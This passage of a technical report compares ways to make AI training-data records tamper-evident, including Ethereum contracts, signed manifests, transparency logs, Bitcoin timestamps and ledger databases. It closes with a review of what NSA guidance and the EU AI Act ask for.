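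A calculated private key would be as dangerous as a stolen one, but a contract could limit the damage by having each registration name a new, unused address as the next owner. An Ethereum address is part of a hash of the public key, and the public key becomes visible only when the address sends its first transaction. An attacker would have to calculate the private key and submit a rival transaction in the few seconds before the real one entered a block. After that, the old key would have no authority. This would protect the registry from false updates but not the chain itself, whose validators would also need new signatures.

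Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of the cipher AES. The scheme uses neither, but the attack on HAWK is a reminder that a newer signature method may also fail. ML-DSA-65, which Dahme chose for signing the stages of a training pipeline, is one of the NIST standards that the December findings do not affect.

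The EDPB recommends an emergency plan for replacing a broken algorithm, along with regular reviews of the risk. For a dataset registry, the owner can compute a second root with SHA3-256, a standard hash function with a different internal design, and store it beside the first. The extra storage slot costs about 0.2 cents at late-2026 prices. With both roots stored, an attacker would need a false dataset that matches both. The owner has to register the second root while SHA-256 is still secure, because after it is broken nobody could be sure which of two matching datasets was the original.

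## Whether the record needs a blockchain

In this scheme, the blockchain stores a 32-byte hash where people who can write to the cloud store can't change it. Other places can do the same, and most are free and simpler to use. The choice depends mainly on who needs to trust the record.

### A root on a separate device

If the road-sign company trains the model itself, it can compute the Merkle root before uploading the photographs and save it on a laptop that the cloud account does not control. The root is 64 characters long, so the company could also print it. Before training, the company recomputes the root from the downloaded files and compares it with the saved copy. Neither the cloud provider nor a thief with the cloud password can alter that copy, so it protects the company as well as a contract would.

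The note also leaves the company with less to maintain. If it can keep the contract's address and the other values a verifier needs out of an intruder's reach, it can keep the root in the same place, although it then has to add a new root for every version.

A laptop can break or fall into an intruder's hands, but a printed copy in a safe solves most of that problem. It is harder to give outsiders a reason to believe the note, because after an accident the company could hash any files it liked and claim the result had been the root all along.

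### Signed manifests

The company can let outsiders check the dataset by signing the root. It writes the dataset's name, version number, file count and root into a file called a manifest, signs it with a private key, and stores the manifest and signature beside the photographs. An attacker can replace an ordinary checksum file but cannot sign a new manifest without the key. Once a verifier has the company's public key from a trustworthy source, they can check every later version without contacting the company.

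Software companies already sign the hashes of finished models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signed manifest that lists the hash of every file in a model. Signing each file separately would leave users with many signatures to fetch and check. Because each file has its own hash, a computer can hash files in parallel, and users can check only the files they need.

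*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such manifests. The signer can use an ordinary key, a certificate from a company's own authority, or a one-time key tied to a login. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how customers can check the signatures.

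Signing datasets is less established. Maruseac and colleagues' format can list datasets alongside a model's weights and settings, but CoSAI expects to extend the practice to datasets only "once the software components are in place". A 2025 talk at SciPy, a scientific software conference, proposed a single manifest for models and datasets, so that a developer could find every model trained on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned. C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of media, includes a chapter on signed credentials for training datasets in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. In March 2026, Sharif submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposing another method of attesting training data. The draft was due to expire on October 2.

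The signature on an old manifest remains valid after the dataset changes, a weakness that a contract avoids. Suppose version 2 of the road-sign dataset corrects some wrong labels. An intruder can put back the version 1 files with their genuine manifest, and the check will pass unless the verifier knows that version 2 exists. The company can limit this by putting an expiry date in each manifest and signing a new one every month.

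The company could also sign two different manifests for version 2 and give one to the trainer and the other to an auditor. Both signatures would be valid, and neither recipient would notice unless they compared roots. A thief with the signing key could likewise sign a manifest for altered data and show it only to the trainer.

CoSAI warns that signing keys can leak and cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example. But the intruders in that case altered the software before the company signed it, so better protection of the key would not have helped. A data owner who signs whatever is in the storage bucket at midnight, without checking it first, runs the same risk.

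### Public transparency logs

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets someone sign by logging in to an account, such as a work email account. It issues a certificate for a one-time key, and the certificate expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore records every signature in Rekor, its public log, which makes secret signing much harder.

A transparency log is a Merkle tree that grows only at one end, so consistency proofs can show that no earlier entry has changed. Its operator regularly signs the newest root. If verifiers accept only manifests that come with a Merkle proof that they are in the log, someone who steals the signing key cannot use a false manifest without also publishing it. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* gives the reason for the log as preventing anyone from making a signature and then hiding it.

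Someone still has to monitor the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that an attacker who takes over an account can sign a malicious entry, which the log will record like any other. Trail of Bits, a security firm, therefore improved a program that alerts software maintainers to new signatures on their packages. A data owner would need a similar alert, just as the owner of a registered dataset needs to watch the contract's events.

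A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show the false entry only to the trainer. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* describes witnessing as the protection against this. Witnesses are independent parties that remember the last root they saw and sign a new one only after checking that the log has merely grown. Verifiers then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are w witnesses and verifiers require t signatures, two conflicting roots can both pass only if at least

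2t − w

witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, three would have to cheat.

Sigstore has built witnessing into the new version of its log, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*. *Rekor v2 GA* announces that this version is ready for general use and costs less to run.

A log is less convenient than a contract for finding the current version. A Merkle proof shows that version 1 is in the log, but not that the owner has not added version 2. The verifier has to search the later entries or rely on someone who does, whereas one call to the registry contract returns the latest root.

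### Timestamps

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date. Traditionally, a company called a timestamp authority signs the file's digest together with the time, and verifiers trust its clock and key.

OpenTimestamps, an open-source project that Peter Todd announced in 2016, uses the Bitcoin blockchain instead. The user's program hashes the file, adds a random number, hashes the result and sends this second hash to several servers. Each server combines hashes from many users into a Merkle tree and puts the root into one Bitcoin transaction. The user gets back a small proof file with the hashes that lead from the original file to the Bitcoin block. Users pay nothing, because the servers cover the transaction fee. A server can fail to process a hash, but it cannot backdate one.

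A timestamp does not show who made a file or whether it is the latest version. An intruder can timestamp an altered dataset too, though only with a later date. Timestamps are therefore most useful on signed manifests. If the road-sign company timestamps its manifest in March and a thief steals the signing key in June, the thief can sign a manifest dated March but cannot get a March timestamp for it.

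A Bitcoin timestamp also helps if the signature method fails, because the timestamp depends on hashes and the computing work behind each block, not on signatures. If someone learns to forge the company's signatures in 2030, a 2026 timestamp will still show that a signed manifest is older than the forgeries.

### Write-once storage and ledger databases

Some cloud stores can lock a file so that nobody can overwrite or delete it before a set date. The owner can keep the root in a locked file, or lock the whole dataset to stop a thief from changing it. The thief could still add files or redirect the training program to an altered copy, so the trainer should check the data even if it is locked. Some services offer a weaker lock that an administrator can remove.

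The provider enforces the lock, so this does not protect against the provider. An owner who worries about that can store the photographs with one company and the root in locked storage at another. The two companies would then have to work together to hide a change.

A ledger database links its entries by hashes, as a blockchain does, but one organisation runs it. Witanto and colleagues named three examples in 2022: immudb, Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) and Azure's append-only ledger. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists QLDB as closed since July 31, 2025. In *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, Vanhove (2024), who works for Microsoft, recommends the company's own database as a replacement and says that its ledger feature costs nothing extra. Vanhove adds that the database Amazon suggested to its customers keeps detailed audit logs but offers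 no cryptographic way to verify them.

The Azure SQL ledger produces digests of its newest block, which auditors use to check the database. Microsoft warns that these digests must be stored where the database's privileged users cannot tamper with them. It suggests locked cloud storage, write-once devices on the customer's premises or Azure Confidential Ledger. An owner who puts a 32-byte root in the database therefore has another digest to protect. The ledger is worthwhile for a long history of label corrections, where one digest covers thousands of entries, but not for a single root.

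Azure Confidential Ledger is a small permissioned blockchain that Microsoft was still offering in August 2026. Its nodes run in enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that Microsoft claims keep out even the cloud administrator. In its documentation, Microsoft suggests using the ledger to store signatures for files kept in Azure's object store. An owner whose photographs are also in Azure would rely on the enclaves to protect the record from the company that runs both services.

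Witanto and colleagues reject ledger databases for two reasons, and only one is convincing. The unconvincing one is that without a consensus protocol there is "no control over who can append", so someone impersonating a user could add false data. But a database controls who may add entries through passwords and permissions. Consensus makes the nodes agree on which transactions to accept and in what order. It does not check who is using a key, so honest nodes will accept a transaction that a thief signs with a stolen one. Anyone may send transactions on a public chain, and an access rule, the `require` line in the registry contract, keeps strangers from replacing the root. Witanto and colleagues' own architecture also limits users by assigning them roles, which an administrator can revoke.

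The better argument for a blockchain is that a ledger database has a central operator, who can rewrite the entries and recompute all the hashes without anyone noticing, unless someone outside has kept an earlier digest. A blockchain makes such tampering much harder if separate parties run its nodes.

A blockchain service run by one company can also close. Microsoft announced in May 2021 that it would retire its Azure Blockchain Service that September. According to ITPro's *Microsoft to shut down Azure Blockchain Service*, the service had lasted only two years, and its customers included J.P. Morgan, General Electric and Starbucks.

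### The options side by side

The table covers the case where every verifier gets the public key or the contract's address from a trustworthy source. The contract's fees are from late 2026.

| Where the root is | Who could change it | Who can check it | What a thief with the key or password can do | Could two parties see different roots? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's separate device | The owner | The owner | Change the note, if the password opens the device | Yes, if the owner gives them different ones | None |
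| Signed manifest | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key | Sign a false version in secret | Yes | None |
| Signed manifest in a witnessed log | Nobody can change an old entry, but the key holder can add new ones | Anyone | Add a false version in public | Only if several witnesses cheat | Free on Sigstore's public log |
| Signed manifest with a Bitcoin timestamp | The key holder, but not with an earlier date | Anyone with the public key | Sign a false version in secret, with a later date | Yes | Free |
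| Locked storage at a second provider | That provider | Anyone the owner gives access | Add a false file but not replace the old one | Yes, if that provider cheats | The price of storing a tiny file |
| Ledger database | Its operator, if nobody keeps digests elsewhere | Anyone with access to the database | Add a false entry | Yes, if the operator cheats | No extra charge in Azure SQL |
| Contract on Ethereum | The holder of the owner's key, in public | Anyone | Replace the current root for everybody, in public | Only through a dishonest node or before the block is final | 0.8 cents, then 0.3 cents per version |

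A thief who steals the key for a manifest can deceive one trainer without anyone else knowing. If the key is for a contract, the false root reaches every verifier who asks for the latest version, but the owner can see it immediately.

### The case for a contract

A contract is most useful when several parties need the same record and none trusts another to keep it. Suppose a photo agency sells the road-sign dataset to a car maker, which hires a contractor to train the model on a cloud provider's machines. Two years later, one car misreads a stop sign. The agency says it delivered correct labels, the contractor says it trained on the files it downloaded, and the cloud provider says nothing changed in storage. Each could have edited its own records, but none can edit a root that the agency registered in the contract before delivery.

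An insurer or a court could hash the contractor's saved copy of the training data and compare it with the registered root. This would work even if the agency had gone out of business, because the root does not depend on the agency's website or servers. If the copy matched, the agency could not blame the contractor or the cloud provider for changing the labels.

Wonjiga, Peisert and colleagues (2019), in *Blockchain as a Trusted Component in Cloud SLA Verification*, built a prototype for disputes of this kind between a customer and a cloud provider. They point out that cloud contracts usually promise that data will be available, but not that it will be unaltered. They also note that a customer who reports a breach depends on the provider to confirm it. A customer might also invent a breach to claim compensation, so each side needs evidence that the other cannot change.

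In the prototype, the customer uploads a file and its hash. The provider also hashes the file, and if the two hashes match, both parties submit the hash to a contract on a shared permissioned chain. The contract stores it once and gives both parties the same block number. To check the file later, the customer sends the provider a random string, which the provider must hash together with the whole file. The customer calculated the correct answers before the upload, so it doesn't need to download the file. Daily checks for five years require 1,825 strings. Hashing a 16 GB file took 3.4 seconds, so preparing the answers for a file of that size would take about an hour and three-quarters on one processor core.

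If the answer is wrong, the customer can claim compensation. The provider can defend itself by producing a file that matches the hash on the chain. The record cannot show who damaged the file. Wonjiga and colleagues acknowledge that a shared record "does not automatically resolve a conflict", but say it could help in legal proceedings.

The prototype would be weak evidence against a dishonest provider. Wonjiga and colleagues allowed for an attacker altering the stored data, but assumed that the provider would not do so on purpose and that the inputs to the hash were not malicious. They therefore used xxHash, a fast non-cryptographic function. A provider that had lost the original could construct a different file with the same hash, which SHA-256 would prevent. The measured times (0.7 seconds to record a hash and about 6% extra to check a download) leave out real network delays because all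 ten members of the chain ran on one machine.

A witnessed log would provide much of the same evidence, but a contract can also enforce rules. It can delay a new root for two days, require two signatures or reject an update that changes old files. It can also hold a deposit, which a log does not, and make a payment depend on the root. In the training system by Su and colleagues, for example, a provider loses its deposit if its work fails a test. A public chain also keeps running if any one company loses interest, although the owner still has to keep the data and the contract's address.

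### The case against a contract

Most owners do not need a record that protects them from everybody. The known cases of loose permissions and stolen keys involve outsiders who got into a cloud account. A Merkle root stored on a laptop or a signed manifest works as well against such intruders as a smart contract does, provided that the intruders cannot reach the laptop or the signing key.

The verifier also needs a trustworthy source for the contract's address. If that source is the company's website, the company could publish a public key there instead, and the verifier could use it to check signed manifests. An intruder who controlled the website could replace either the address or the key.

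Even settling a dispute between a customer and a cloud provider does not require a blockchain. After the upload, each party can sign the digest and give the signature to the other as a receipt. The receipts confirm which bytes the provider received, so neither party can later claim a different digest. If they update the file, each new receipt can include a version number, so that neither can present an old receipt as the latest while the other has a newer one. A timestamp on each receipt would settle the dates. A shared record becomes more useful when many parties are involved, or when outsiders need to find the digest without asking either side.

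Dahme, whose firm invests in blockchain companies, treats a blockchain as only one of three places to publish a dataset's root. The others are git, a system that records changes to files, and Certificate Transparency, the public logs for website certificates. The administrator of a git repository can rewrite its history unnoticed unless other people keep copies, and the certificate logs are not designed to accept arbitrary digests. Rekor is a better fit for a signed dataset.

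Maintaining a contract is a bigger burden than the fee of less than a cent. Somebody has to protect another private key, watch for unexpected registrations, query several nodes and adjust the scripts when Ethereum changes its gas rules. A mistake in the contract may force a move to a new address. For hospital records, the owner also has to justify permanently publishing even a salted hash. A team that already works with Ethereum may find this easy, but others might achieve more by spending the same effort on reviewing labels or running full checks before training.

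The strongest argument for a blockchain is that an owner cannot always predict who will need the evidence, but a free timestamp on a signed manifest also covers that possibility. Without either, a company that keeps its root on a laptop in 2026 cannot prove to a court in 2028 what the root was. A smart contract is therefore clearly worth having only for users who need automatic payments or enforced update rules, or who cannot agree on anyone to run a log.

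### What official guidance asks for

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is aimed mainly at US government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend that organisations:

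- use cryptographic hashes to check data in storage and during transfer
- sign the original dataset, and have whoever makes a later revision sign it too
- use signature methods that resist quantum computers
- keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data.

They also say the trainer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the trainer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

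The recommendations do not mention blockchains. The agencies want the ledger to help ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". A contract or a witnessed log can do this, but a database that the owner runs alone can do it only if outsiders keep its digests. The agencies also accept that an organisation may need to delete old material from an append-only store, which is easier in a database than on a public chain.

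A contract alone would not meet the recommendation on signatures, because Ethereum accounts do not use quantum-resistant ones. The owner could sign the manifest with a method such as ML-DSA-65 and register its digest in the contract. But once the manifest is signed this way, the contract mainly adds a public date and a record of the latest version.

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to use technical solutions that suit the circumstances and risks. These must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article does not mention hashes, signatures or blockchains.

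Comparing a dataset with a registered root would help a developer detect an attack but not prevent one, and resolving one would also require a clean backup and a plan for retraining. Registering roots alone would therefore cover a small part of what paragraph 5 describes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

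### Deployments and prototypes

Companies already use signed manifests and transparency logs in production. The clearest example is NVIDIA's signed catalogue of finished models. Customers can use its signatures to check that a model has not changed since NVIDIA signed it, but not whether anyone altered the training data beforehand.

The contract designs for checking stored data and AI work are at an earlier stage. Tadi and colleagues used a private test chain with synthetic files, and Wonjiga and colleagues simulated their consortium. Alimoğlu and Santos, who recorded steps in AI work rather than datasets, used public test networks. These experiments measured gas, speed and the detection of planted changes, but not whether a company would watch for false registrations or stop a training run after a mismatch.

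Filecoin's proof of data possession goes further, because it runs on a public main network. Filecoin Foundation, which promotes the network, suggests that the proof suits AI datasets, but this does not establish that anyone checks the data again before training. To find out whether a deployment protects a model, a customer would have to ask which dataset root is on the chain, who compares the training files with it, and whether the training program stops when they differ.
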